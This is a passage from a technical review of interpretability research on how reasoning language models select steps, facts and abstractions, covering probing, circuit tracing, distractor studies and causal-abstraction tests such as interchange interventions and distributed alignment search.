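Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, asked whether a model's activations contain information about how important a step is before the model has written the remaining steps. They studied five reasoning models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. They kept only problems that a model solved with a chain of thought and usually failed without one, so the written steps were helping the model solve them.

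They counted a step as important if the model could not do without it. For each chain, they searched for a short subset of the steps that met two conditions. When the model saw only that subset, it had to answer correctly in at least four out of five attempts. The subset also had to be fairly natural for the model to write, which rules out a single line that states the answer. They measured this with perplexity, a score for how surprising a model finds a text:

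attainability = 1 − (P(subset) − P(full chain)) / (P(bare answer) − P(full chain))

If the perplexity is 1.5 for the full chain, 11.5 for the bare answer and 3 for the subset, the attainability is 1 − 1.5 / 10 = 0.85, which is above the threshold of 0.8.

Trying every subset would take far too long, so the researchers removed steps one at a time, starting with those that seemed least important. When they ranked the steps by how strongly each one influenced later steps inside the model, the final subset contained between 18 and 31 percent of the steps. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked them by reading the text, between 31 and 43 percent remained, which was worse than removing steps in random order. Having a strong language model read a chain of thought is evidently a poor way to identify the steps that the original model needs, which is another reason to distrust labels that come from reading.

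Nikankin and colleagues then trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones using the activations at each step. The probes were right about 80 percent of the time or more, while Gemini was right no more than 60 percent of the time, even when it saw the preceding text. A transformer attends only to earlier positions, so these activations don't depend on the text the model wrote later. When the model processed a step without the text before it, the probes' accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points.

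In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers passed one model's chain through a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. This probe predicted which steps mattered to the first model about as well as a probe on the first model's own activations. Since the second model had no part in writing the chain, the result suggests that the probes pick up something a reader can work out from the problem and the text so far. They may not show that the first model anticipated which steps it would need. The probes also leave open whether the representation guides the model's writing, because the researchers did not alter it to see what the model would do.

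The same paper seems to conflict with *Thought Anchors* in one respect. When Nikankin and colleagues deleted a single step from a chain, or replaced it with filler, the model could almost always still reach the right answer. They also tried to sort the important steps by function and found no useful categories. But the interventions in the two papers happen at different times. Deleting "convert to decimal first" from a finished chain leaves the conversion and its result in place. With resampling, the model rewrites that sentence and continues from there, so it may never do the conversion. Deletion therefore tests which steps hold results that the answer depends on, and resampling is the better test for choices.

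### What forms the next operation

Jeong and colleagues found that probes can also detect what kind of step a model is taking. Their eight labels come from *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Pólya's book on problem solving, and include extracting information, breaking a problem down, recalling a formula, deduction and arithmetic. GPT-5 labeled chains of thought from three models with 7, 8 and 31 billion parameters. On a sample of 84 passages, its labels matched those of most human annotators 76 percent of the time. The researchers treat the labels as approximate descriptions of what the text does, not as hidden states of mind.

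To find out how an operation takes shape, the researchers reran the model on the fixed text of each chain. At the first token of a new operation, they blocked the model's attention to the preceding 30 tokens and measured how strongly the activations still matched the operation that follows. This weakened the match. Blocking attention to the whole previous operation also weakened it, but by less, and blocking a random earlier stretch generally had the smallest effect.

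Any probe might perform worse when the model loses 30 tokens of context, so the researchers ran a comparison on *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. They labelled passages of the novel as questions, responses, assertions and so on, trained probes for these labels in the same way, and again blocked the preceding 30 tokens. On average, the match did not weaken. However, the novel's labels were much harder to read from the activations than the reasoning operations were, which makes the comparison less reliable.

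The result fits a model that uses what it has just written to choose the kind of step it takes next. In the comparison with the novel, though, the drop was statistically reliable for only five of the eight operations. It was not reliable for breaking a problem down, deduction or algebraic manipulation. The sample was small, but these include some of the steps where choosing well is hardest, and an effect there would have been the most informative.

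Another of their findings may matter more for the choice definition. In chains that led to a wrong answer, they compared steps that contained a factual error, such as bad arithmetic, with sound steps of the same kind. The probes identified the operation almost as well in the faulty steps, scoring 0.955 compared with 0.971 on sound ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The activations therefore reflect the selected kind of operation even when the model applies it incorrectly, as when it writes 22 + 7 = 28. The experiments did not test whether this representation steers the next step.

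### Whether training adds abilities or teaches when to use them

Reasoning models start as ordinary language models, called base models, and become much better at mathematics through further training. This training might teach them new operations, or it might teach them when to use the ones they already have. Under the choice definition, it could give them more abstractions or improve how they choose among them.

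Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by trying to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. They compared nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning on their own attempts, and four by distillation, which here meant imitating the chains of thought of a stronger model, R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training.

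To get a list of operations, they first averaged the activations over each sentence in a reasoning model's chains. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each average as a combination of a few recurring patterns. They limited it to between 5 and 15 patterns per model so that the patterns would capture only broad types of step. A language model then described each type from examples. When the researchers retrained one of these autoencoders from different random starting points, 93 percent of the patterns matched from one run to the next.

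Next they trained a vector to produce each type of step in the base model. Adding the vector to the base model's activations makes it continue more like the reasoning model. They then combined the two models into a hybrid. Both models read the text so far and predict the next token. If the predictions match, the hybrid writes that token. If they differ, the most active pattern in the reasoning model determines which vector to add to the base model, which then writes the next token. The base model therefore writes every token, while the reasoning model determines when to add a vector and which one.

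They measured success by how much of the gap in accuracy the hybrid closed:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the largest base model scored 69.5 percent and its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning scored 97.2. The hybrid, which steered the base model on fewer than 12 percent of tokens, scored 95.5, recovering about 94 percent of the gap. Across three sets of math problems, the hybrids recovered about 76 percent of the gap for models trained with reinforcement learning. The paper reports an average of 11 percent for the distilled models, but its individual results for the three sets average somewhat less.

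In two of the pairs from reinforcement learning, the full hybrid recovered about 77 percent of the gap. Recovery fell to between 20 and 28 percent when the timing was right but the type of step was chosen at random. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions recovered 28 percent of the gap in the larger model and led to negative recovery in the smaller one. Both the type of step and its timing contribute, as one would expect if choosing the next step is a separate skill.

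Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, and that distillation teaches it new ones. Their evidence for the first claim is stronger. As they acknowledge, a distilled model's hybrid may fail because the base model lacks the operations or because the method did not find the right vectors. Larger distilled models recovered more, up to about 32 percent on GSM8K, which could mean that larger base models already have more of the operations.

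The 76 percent average also overstates recovery in the harder cases. The smallest model trained with reinforcement learning recovered nearly all of its gap on the two harder sets, but that gap was only about 10 points. The two largest had gaps of 22 to 35 points on those sets and recovered 49 to 60 percent. The source of the remaining gap is unknown and could include abilities that training added. All nine reasoning models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the result may not hold for the much stronger systems of late 2026.

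The choice definition treats how well a model selects operations as a separate part of reasoning, and the hybrid is so far the clearest sign that training can improve this selection without adding many new operations. A sceptic can read the experiment as support for Højer's account of regularities in the data, because if base models already contain these operations, they learned them by predicting text. But that account does little to explain why selecting among the regularities at the right moments should raise a model's accuracy by 20 points or more.

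The operations are types of step, such as verifying a result or setting a subgoal, that are much broader than a rule like clock addition. The reasoning model supplies more than a schedule of these steps, because Venhoff and colleagues trained the vectors and their strengths to reproduce its next tokens. A vector that starts a calculation does not pick the numbers for it, so in the train question the base model would still have to choose the 7 hours over the 35 euros.

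## How a model selects relevant facts before it writes

In the train question, a model has to use the 7 hours and ignore the 35 euros. It may write this choice down, but even the first word of its reasoning depends on what the network has computed from the prompt. Researchers who study selection before the model writes need a problem that includes an irrelevant fact and is small enough for them to trace the network's computation.

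### A logic puzzle with a spare rule

*A Implies B* (2024), by researchers at Purdue University and Google, uses puzzles with two rules and three facts. For example, the rules might be that P or Q implies R, and that S implies T. The facts are that P is true, Q is false and S is true, and the question is whether R is true. After seeing a few worked examples, a model answers with a short proof: P is true, P or Q implies R, so R is true.

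The researchers focused on the first word of the proof. To write "P" first, the model has to find the rule about R, ignore the rule about T, look up P and Q, and work out that P determines the answer. If the question is about T instead, the proof should begin with "S". The model has written nothing yet, so it must do all of this inside the network.

The open models Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B wrote correct proofs for 70 and 83 percent of the puzzles with "or", respectively. Every mistake they made on an "or" rule began at the first word. The larger Gemma-2-27B, which also had to handle "and", reached 86 percent.

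### Four groups of attention heads

An attention head computes its scores by comparing a query vector at the position it writes to with a key vector at each position it can read from. It copies a third vector, the value, from those positions. Patching a head's query or keys therefore changes where it attends, while patching its values changes what it copies.

The researchers ran each puzzle once with the question about R and once with the question about T. They then patched heads from one run into the other to see which ones moved the model towards the other answer. Only a few did, and the feed-forward layers had little effect. In Gemma-2-9B, the important heads fell into four groups, which lie in roughly this order from earlier to later layers:

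- Rule-locating heads work at the letter R in the question. The clearest example puts more than 85 percent of its attention on the R that ends the rule "P or Q implies R".
- Mover heads copy this result to the end of the prompt, where the model will begin its answer. They attend to the question's letter whichever letter it is, so only their values change with the question.
- Fact-processing heads attend to the facts. One of them puts about 60 percent of its attention on the sentence that states the relevant fact.
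- Decision heads attend to the letter that should begin the proof. When the model is right, one of them puts about 80 percent of its attention there.

The researchers checked these roles with narrower changes. Reversing the order of the two rules moves the rule that a rule-locating head has to find without changing the answer. When they patched in keys from the reversed prompt, the rule-locating heads' keys did the most damage. They also made P false and Q true, so that the proof should begin with "Q". In Mistral-7B, the only keys with a sizeable effect were those in the facts that the fact-processing heads use, which moved the model about a third of the way to the new answer. The decision heads relied on what earlier heads had gathered instead of reading the truth values directly.

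### Whether the circuit is enough

These patches show that the model needs the heads. To test whether the heads are sufficient, the researchers ran the puzzle about R but froze every other attention head at its activations from the run about T. They measured the result as

score = Δ(with frozen heads) / Δ(normal run)

where Δ is how strongly the model favours the right first word over the one that the other question calls for. A score of 1 means that the model favours the right word as strongly as usual, and −1 means that it favours the wrong word just as strongly.

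| Heads running normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Circuit without rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Circuit without mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| Circuit without fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Circuit without decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

The circuit in Gemma-2-9B has only 13 attention heads, yet it restores nearly all of the preference for the right word. Removing any one group of these heads eliminates most of the effect.

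The 13 heads are sufficient only in a narrow sense. The two runs differ by a single letter in the question, so the frozen heads still supply everything that doesn't depend on the question, including the earlier layers' representations of the rules and facts. The researchers also did not freeze the feed-forward layers. The test shows that the 13 heads can direct the model to the right rule and fact, the step that the choice definition calls selection.

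The researchers analysed Gemma-2-27B less fully because they lacked the computing power. It has the same four groups, but some of its fact-processing heads affect the answer directly instead of passing through the decision heads. It also has heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". If the first rule says "P and Q", the fact that Q is false determines the answer and the proof should begin with "Q", so the model has to treat the same facts differently than it would for "P or Q". Patching these heads strongly affected the decision about where to begin. They are the closest thing in the study to a mechanism for choosing an abstraction, because "and" and "or" are general rules for combining any two facts.

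The study explains these models' successes better than their failures. Its puzzles need only one rule each, and it leaves longer chains of reasoning and an analysis of errors to future work.

### Sorting facts before anyone asks

The Mistral and Gemma circuits do most of their computation after the question appears. The researchers call this lazy reasoning. It surprised them because a three-layer transformer they had trained only on these puzzles already held a partial answer in its second layer, and its parts had less distinct roles.

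Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found even more preparation in small models of this kind. They trained a 12-layer model from scratch on artificial word problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. They kept the arithmetic easy by making numbers wrap round at 23. The problems were varied enough to need more than 90 trillion solution templates, far too many for the model to memorise. It solved about 99 percent of new problems like those in its training data, and many that needed more steps than any it had seen.

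Suppose X is 3 + 2, E is 3 + X and Y is X + 2, and the problem is to find Y. The shortest solution computes X and then Y, and never mentions E. The model nearly always wrote the shortest solution. To do this, it must distinguish the quantities it needs from the others before it writes about them.

Ye and colleagues trained probes to find out when a model selects the relevant facts. After the model had read the problem and the question, a probe could predict whether a given quantity was necessary with 99.6 percent accuracy on problems of 21 operations, the longest in training, and 95.5 percent on problems of 32. Before the model had seen the question, another probe could identify which quantities depended on which, even among quantities the answer didn't need.

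The probes leave some doubt about when the model determines which quantities it needs. To probe for a quantity, Ye and colleagues added its description to the end of the prompt and read the activations there, so the model might have determined whether it needed that quantity while processing the description.

The model's mistakes are better evidence that the probes detected something real. When Ye and colleagues changed which quantity a problem asked for, the model sometimes computed a quantity it didn't need. The probe had wrongly marked between about half and five sixths of these quantities as necessary, depending on the test. Because the probe did this before the model wrote its solution, many of the unnecessary steps came from bad planning rather than from slips while writing. The study did not patch the representation of "necessary" to test whether it causes the model to compute a quantity.

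Differences in training may explain why small models compute more in advance than the Mistral and Gemma models. A model trained only on word problems about related quantities always needs the relations between those quantities. A general model can rarely predict what someone will ask about a passage, so computing every possible answer in advance would waste much of its capacity.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

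A model also has to choose among facts stored in its weights, which it cannot find by attending to the right sentence in the prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces an example in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly continued with "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so the model could have first recalled that Dallas is in Texas or relied on a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

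To trace the computation, researchers trained a replacement model that imitates Haiku's feed-forward layers with 30 million features, most of which are inactive on any one prompt. They labelled the active features by looking at other text that activates them, grouped similar ones, and drew a graph of how the groups influence one another. In the graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", which combines with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". A second path goes directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used the two-step route and the shortcut in parallel.

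The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but not the features that call for a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that call for a capital made Haiku continue with something other than a capital.

The researchers then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the expected answer, because the swap changed the information but kept the abstraction, "the capital of". Swapping in places that are not American states also worked, but sometimes required a stronger intervention.

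The model evidently uses "Texas" as an intermediate result, as the choice definition requires of a reasoning step inside the network. The example provides less evidence about how the model selects facts, because the prompt names only one city and contains no irrelevant facts to ignore.

The method also leaves out much of what a study of selection needs, because the replacement model takes Haiku's attention scores as given. It can show that information about Dallas reached a later position, but not why the attention heads moved that information instead of something else. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since extended the method to attention, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers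 graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

### What irrelevant text does to a model

Distraction experiments are a harder test of selection because they include information the model should ignore. According to *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), Shi and colleagues added irrelevant information to grade-school mathematics problems and found that it could substantially reduce accuracy.

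Reasoning models also do worse when the prompt contains distracting text. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven of them on 11 sets of tasks, with and without such text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model from 2025, averaged 77.8 without distractors, 70.8 with a random document in the prompt, 62.5 with an unrelated chat history, and 48.0 with text written to resemble the question. Newer models may resist distraction better.

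The average combines tasks with very different results. With the text that resembled the question, Gemini's score fell from 84 to 33 on a test that requires combining facts from several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. A model can easily mistake a plausible passage for a source, but few steps in a mathematics problem depend on finding the right passage. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that distractors hurt performance most when they overlapped with the information a problem requires.

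In *Lost in the Noise*, accuracy declined as the chains of thought became longer, although harder questions may also produce longer chains. Training helped somewhat. With distracting text that resembled the question, Qwen3-4B's average rose from 24.6 to 31.5 after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and to 33.4 with an added reward for identifying the helpful information. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that irrelevant context, such as long passages of Shakespeare placed before a problem, shortens models' reasoning.

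In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside open models, most with about 7 billion parameters. In one example, putting the sentence "Computers are useful" before a prompt for the capital of Germany lowers the score of "Berlin" by 1.1, which would cut the odds of that answer to about a third if the other scores stayed the same. A sentence giving the capital of France raises the score of "Berlin" by 1.8, probably because it demonstrates the task, even though the capital of France isn't part of the answer.

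The model keeps its information about Germany when the irrelevant sentence appears, and the heads that normally read answers from the context barely attend to that sentence, but the outputs of the middle layers' heads still change. Replacing those outputs with ones from a run without the irrelevant text restored 41 to 90 percent of the lost score. Blocking the same heads from attending to the irrelevant text recovered almost nothing, so the text must have influenced them in some other way.

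Part of the damage came from a small set that Kukreja and colleagues call intrusion heads, which do attend to the irrelevant text. What these heads copy from it favours words such as "computers" but does little to oppose "Berlin" directly. The trouble is that a head's attention scores have to add up to one, and attention that goes to computers is no longer available for Germany. If P is what a head copies from the irrelevant text, U is what it copies from everywhere else and a is the share of its attention that goes to the irrelevant text, then blocking that text changes the head's output from

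P + U to U / (1 − a)

With a = 0.4, for example, blocking removes P and makes the contribution from the question about 1.67 times as large.

Blocking about ten heads in this way, roughly 1 percent of the total, recovered an average of 57 percent of the accuracy lost to distractors across four tasks. It also largely preserved the benefit of helpful text. Blocking the 20 highest-scoring heads recovered only about 30 percent, because some of those heads also attend to useful context. The method requires someone to specify which part of the prompt is irrelevant, so that the chosen heads can ignore it.

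### Whether attending to a fact is choosing it

These results are evidence against treating attention as a record of what a model has chosen. Kukreja and colleagues found heads that did not attend to the irrelevant text but whose output still changed because of it. The mover heads in the logic puzzle attend to the same position whichever rule the model needs, so the choice of rule is reflected in the information they copy and not in their attention.

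A head that attends to the right word may not be using information about that word, because by the middle layers the vector at each position also holds information from earlier text. For example, models often store a summary of a sentence at its full stop. Lee, Jo and colleagues found attention maps that show a model attending heavily to distractors before a wrong answer. These maps suggest that the distractors caused the error, but they don't prove it.

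Patching an activation can change a model's answer even if the activation doesn't carry a choice. If a researcher patches a decision head in the logic puzzle and the model then begins its answer with "S", the patch may have copied the finished answer from the other run. A better test would transfer the reason for selecting a fact to a prompt where that reason picks out a different fact.

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested whether the queries of certain attention heads in Llama-70B carry a selection criterion, such as "is a fruit". One prompt gives a list of items and asks for the fruit, and another gives a different list and asks for the vehicle. They saved the queries from the first prompt and inserted them into the second. If the queries carry the criterion, the model should pick the fruit from the second list, and it picked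 the predicted item 86 percent of the time. The two lists had no items in common, so copying an answer from the first could not work. The method still worked 80 percent of the time when the first list contained no fruit, and so no answer to copy.

Removing 79 of these heads, under 2 percent of the model's total, cut accuracy from 100 to 22.5 percent on questions the model had answered correctly, while removing 79 random heads left it at 99.6 percent. The same heads could select people by profession nearly as well as objects by type, but they could not pick out words that rhyme.

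These prompts put the question after the list. When the question came first, transferring the queries had almost no effect. The model could check each item while reading the list and mark the ones that matched, so at the end it only had to find the mark. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by replacing the items' activations so that a wrong item carried the mark, and the model chose that item. Selection can therefore happen as the model reads the facts or when it needs them, and a researcher who looks only at the end of the prompt may miss selection that happened earlier.

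A similar test could show whether a model chooses the duration in the train question. Suppose a second prompt describes a concert that starts at 19:00, lasts 2 hours and costs 50 euros, and asks a question that requires the price. A researcher would copy the queries of the selecting heads from the concert prompt into the train prompt. If these queries carry the choice of "the price", the model should add the train's price, 35, to 22:00 and answer 09:00. An answer of 00:00 would mean the patch had carried over the number 50, and an answer of "35 euros" would mean it had replaced the whole question.

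Selecting relevant facts would be harder than finding a fruit in a list, because the model has to do something with what it selects. Sen Sharma and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they asked a model how many items in a list matched a criterion. The attention heads that controlled selection in the simpler tasks did not control the count. Accuracy stayed at about 90 percent even after they removed the 64 heads they had identified for counting, so the model must have had another way to find the matching items.

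## How to test that a model uses a given abstraction

After a model has picked out 22:00 and 7 hours in the train question, it has to combine them. Ordinary arithmetic and clock addition both lead to 05:00, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory behind the usual test. A researcher writes each method as a small algorithm and proposes which activations correspond to which of its steps, then swaps those activations between two questions and checks whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm's would.

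### Algorithms and networks as causal models

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. Intervening on a variable means setting its value directly and computing everything that depends on it as usual.

Geiger uses two-digit addition as an example. The inputs are four digits. An intermediate variable, the carry, is 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. The tens part of the answer is the sum of the two tens digits and the carry. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. Setting the carry to 0 changes the answer to 32. This wrong answer is a useful prediction because we would have no particular reason to expect it from a network that adds in some other way.

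A neural network is also a causal model, whose variables are its activations. It has far more variables than the algorithm, so the researcher needs an alignment between the two. The alignment assigns a separate group of activations to each variable of the algorithm and leaves the rest unassigned. It also translates patterns of activation into values, and many patterns can stand for the same value. For example, the network's activations will differ between 17 + 25 and 38 + 44, but both should translate to a carry of 1.

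The swap is a form of activation patching called an interchange intervention. The network answers one question, the base, with some of its activations replaced by those from another question, the source. Suppose the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, where the carry is 0. The researcher replaces the activations she thinks hold the carry with those from the source. If she has found the carry, the network should answer 32. An answer of 77 would mean that she had moved the whole result across, and an answer of 42 would suggest that these activations don't affect the answer here.

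The algorithm is an exact causal abstraction of the network if

τ(L after swap i) = H after swap ω(i), for every swap i

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, ω(i) is the swap in the algorithm that matches swap i in the network, and τ translates activations into the algorithm's values. In other words, swapping and then translating has to give the same result as translating and then swapping.

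Geiger and colleagues show this for a small network whose weights they set by hand. It receives two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 (81 × 81) ways to choose a base and a source for swapping one of the intermediate results. The network and the algorithm give the same output for all of them.

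### Interchange intervention accuracy

Nobody can run every possible swap on a language model, and trained networks rarely fit an algorithm perfectly. Researchers therefore sample pairs of questions and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, which is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

IIA = (1/n) · Σ 1[N(b, s) = A(b, s)], summed over n pairs of a base b and a source s

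N(b, s) is the network's output on b after the swap from s, and A(b, s) is the algorithm's output after the matching swap. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they don't. If the base and the source are always the same question, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the share of questions on which the network and the algorithm agree. Only pairs of different questions add information beyond that agreement.

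### Telling 29 from 5

On the plain-sum hypothesis, the model holds 29 before it removes 24, while on the clock-position hypothesis it only ever holds 5. Suppose a researcher swaps in activations from a prompt about a train that leaves at 22:00 and takes 8 hours. The plain sum becomes 30 and the clock position becomes 6, and both give 06:00. The two hypotheses predict the same answer for any other train too, because removing whole days from the sum always leaves the clock position, so successful swaps don't favour either hypothesis, however many there are.

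To tell them apart, she has to ask for something that depends on the difference between 29 and 5, such as the day of arrival. With the plain sum, the train arrives the next day if the sum is 24 or more. A model that holds only the clock position needs another method. For journeys shorter than a day, it could compare the arrival time with the departure time and answer "the next day" if the arrival seems to come first. The two hypotheses then give different answers for some pairs:

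| Base | Source | Plain sum | Clock position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00, 7 hours | 22:00, 8 hours | 06:00, next day | 06:00, next day |
| 01:00, 4 hours | 22:00, 7 hours | 05:00, next day | 05:00, same day |
| 22:00, 7 hours | 01:00, 4 hours | 05:00, same day | 05:00, next day |
| 22:00, 7 hours | 09:00, 2 hours | 11:00, same day | 11:00, next day |

The 01:00 train and the 22:00 train that takes 7 hours both arrive at clock position 5, so swapping their clock positions changes nothing. Their sums are 5 and 29, so swapping the sums moves the arrival to a different day. If the 22:00 train is the base, the plain-sum hypothesis implies that the model will say it arrives 17 hours before it leaves, which a model is very unlikely to do by accident.

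The researcher has to test several layers. A model that first computes 29 must convert it to 5 before it answers, so an earlier layer may hold the plain sum even if a late layer behaves like a clock position.

A network can also answer ordinary questions correctly without using the algorithm its designers intended. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) tested this on networks that read handwritten digits. Accuracy on new images of the usual kind was not enough to determine what information a network used, and the intended algorithm wrongly predicted the results of 52 percent of the interventions on one or two variables.

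### What 87 matches in 100 show

Suppose the researcher tests the plain-sum hypothesis on 100 random pairs of trains, and the model's answer matches the predicted one in 87 cases. There are 48 possible answers (24 hours on either of two days), so if the swap just made the model answer at random, about two would match. The activations she swapped clearly carry some information about the arrival.

They may still not carry the sum. If departures and durations are whole hours picked at random, the two hypotheses predict the same answer for about 67 of the 100 pairs, so a model that held only the clock position would score about 67 on a test of the plain-sum hypothesis. The 87 matches might consist of those 67 plus only 20 of the 33 pairs where the hypotheses differ, a success rate of 61 percent. Or they might include all 33, with the failures falling on pairs where the hypotheses agree, which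 would count against both. She needs to score the 33 pairs separately to find out.

The sample is also small, so with 87 matches in 100 random pairs, the true rate probably lies between 79 and 92 percent. If the model gets some train questions wrong even without a swap, it could not have scored 100, so researchers often use only questions that the model answers correctly.

The 13 failures may be more informative than the total. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) divide the inputs into a region where the proposed algorithm predicts the results of the swaps well and one where it doesn't, then look for what distinguishes the two. In a toy logic task, repeating this procedure recovered the whole algorithm from scratch. If all 13 failures involved trips of more than 20 hours, the researcher might conclude that the model uses the plain sum for shorter trips and something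 else for long ones. If the failures followed no pattern, she would have less reason to trust the hypothesis on any input.

### Learning which activations to swap

These tests assume that the researcher knows where the model keeps the sum. Networks seldom give each quantity its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with two neurons that store two values along axes tilted by 20 degrees. If x is the departure time and z the duration, the neurons hold

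y₁ = 0.94x + 0.34z and y₂ = −0.34x + 0.94z

Suppose the researcher wants to change the departure from 22:00 to 09:00 and keep the duration at 7 hours. She copies y₁ from a train that leaves at 09:00 and takes 2 hours. When later layers undo the tilt, they recover a departure of about 8.9 and a duration of about 2.2, so the swap has changed both values. If she first rotates the axes back by 20 degrees, she can replace the departure alone, and the arrival time becomes 16:00.

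In a real network nobody knows the angle, and the vector has thousands of dimensions. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns the rotation. The researcher chooses a layer, a position in the text and a number of dimensions k. The swap then replaces only the part of the base vector that lies along k learned directions:

h′ = h_b + R Rᵀ (h_s − h_b)

Here h_b and h_s are the vectors from the base and the source, and the k columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors. The search starts with random directions. For each training pair, it makes the swap, runs the rest of the network and compares the output with the algorithm's output after the matching swap. It then adjusts R to make the algorithm's output more likely, while keeping the network's weights fixed. Afterwards the researcher measures IIA on pairs that the search did not use.

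*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes applying the method to a network that had learned the task with two pairs of shapes from examples. No set of individual neurons matched the steps of the algorithm, but the steps appeared after a rotation of one hidden layer.

DAS is trained to match the algorithm's predictions, so it searches for directions where swaps produce those predictions. A successful DAS result is therefore weaker evidence than a successful swap at a place the researcher chose in advance, and it is weaker the more freedom the search had.

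### Fitting any algorithm to any network

A rotation is a simple kind of mapping, but the definition of causal abstraction allows far more complicated ones. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can take any form, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, under a few further conditions. No two inputs can produce the same activations at any layer, some setting of each layer's activations must lead to each possible output, and the network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

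The proof relies on a mapping complicated enough to calculate the algorithm's values itself. If every question has its own pattern of activations, such a mapping can identify the question from the pattern, calculate the value the algorithm would hold at that point, and put that value in a separate coordinate. After the swap, it can turn the coordinates back into activations that happen to make the network produce the output the algorithm requires. With such mappings, a researcher could "find" both the plain sum and the clock position in the same model, each with a perfect score on the pairs meant to tell them apart.

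Sutter and colleagues also showed that ordinary training can find such mappings. They used Pythia, a family of open research models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the name accordingly. A flexible non-linear mapping gave near-perfect IIA even in untrained networks with random weights, and high scores in trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that could not do the task. Rotations scored close to perfect only in the fully trained version of a larger model, and their scores roughly tracked the model's own ability.

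In the task with two pairs of objects, the test failed for an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Its IIA stayed at about 50 percent with every mapping tried, probably because the mappings were still too small.

If researchers use only rotations, they will miss any quantity that a network stores along a curve or in some other non-linear form, and will wrongly report that the model doesn't use it. A more flexible mapping can avoid this error, but it can also make the model appear to use a variable that it doesn't. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and no general principle determines how flexible the mapping should be.

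### False findings with simple mappings

Even nearly strict mappings can appear to reveal variables that the network doesn't use, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains. Suppose one direction in the activations separates the inputs in some way, and an unrelated direction affects the output. A mapping can tie the two together, so that a swap along the first direction also moves the activations along the second. The output then changes as if the network itself connected the two.

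They demonstrated this with an invented grammar rule in which a male subject takes "is" and a female subject takes "are", as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English follows this rule, but they found a mapping for a one-billion-parameter Pythia model under which swapping the subject's gender changed whether the model favoured a singular or plural verb.

Their other case is the carry in two-digit addition, which interpretability researchers had considered a plausible variable. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, got 99.1 percent of the sums right, but the team could not locate a carry in it using rotations alone. When they also allowed the mapping to stretch and skew two of the rotated dimensions, swaps changed the answers as the algorithm requires. For example, with 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, a successful swap changes the answer from 91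 to 81.

When the team removed those two dimensions altogether, however, the model still got 98.8 percent of its sums right, compared with about 99.1 percent when they removed two random dimensions. The model was apparently not using this "carry" to add. The same signal could also change the answer by amounts other than 10, which has nothing to do with carrying.

Some uncertainty remains because other components can take over when a researcher removes one, and the model could represent a real carry non-linearly. The result still undermines the claim that high IIA is sufficient evidence that a model uses an abstraction, especially since the swaps worked on test questions held out of the search.

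The train test could fail in the same way. One direction might separate journeys that cross midnight from those that don't, and another might push the answer towards "next day". A mapping that linked the two directions would make the model answer that the 01:00 train arrives the next day, as the plain-sum hypothesis requires, even if the model never computed 29.

### Several explanations for one network

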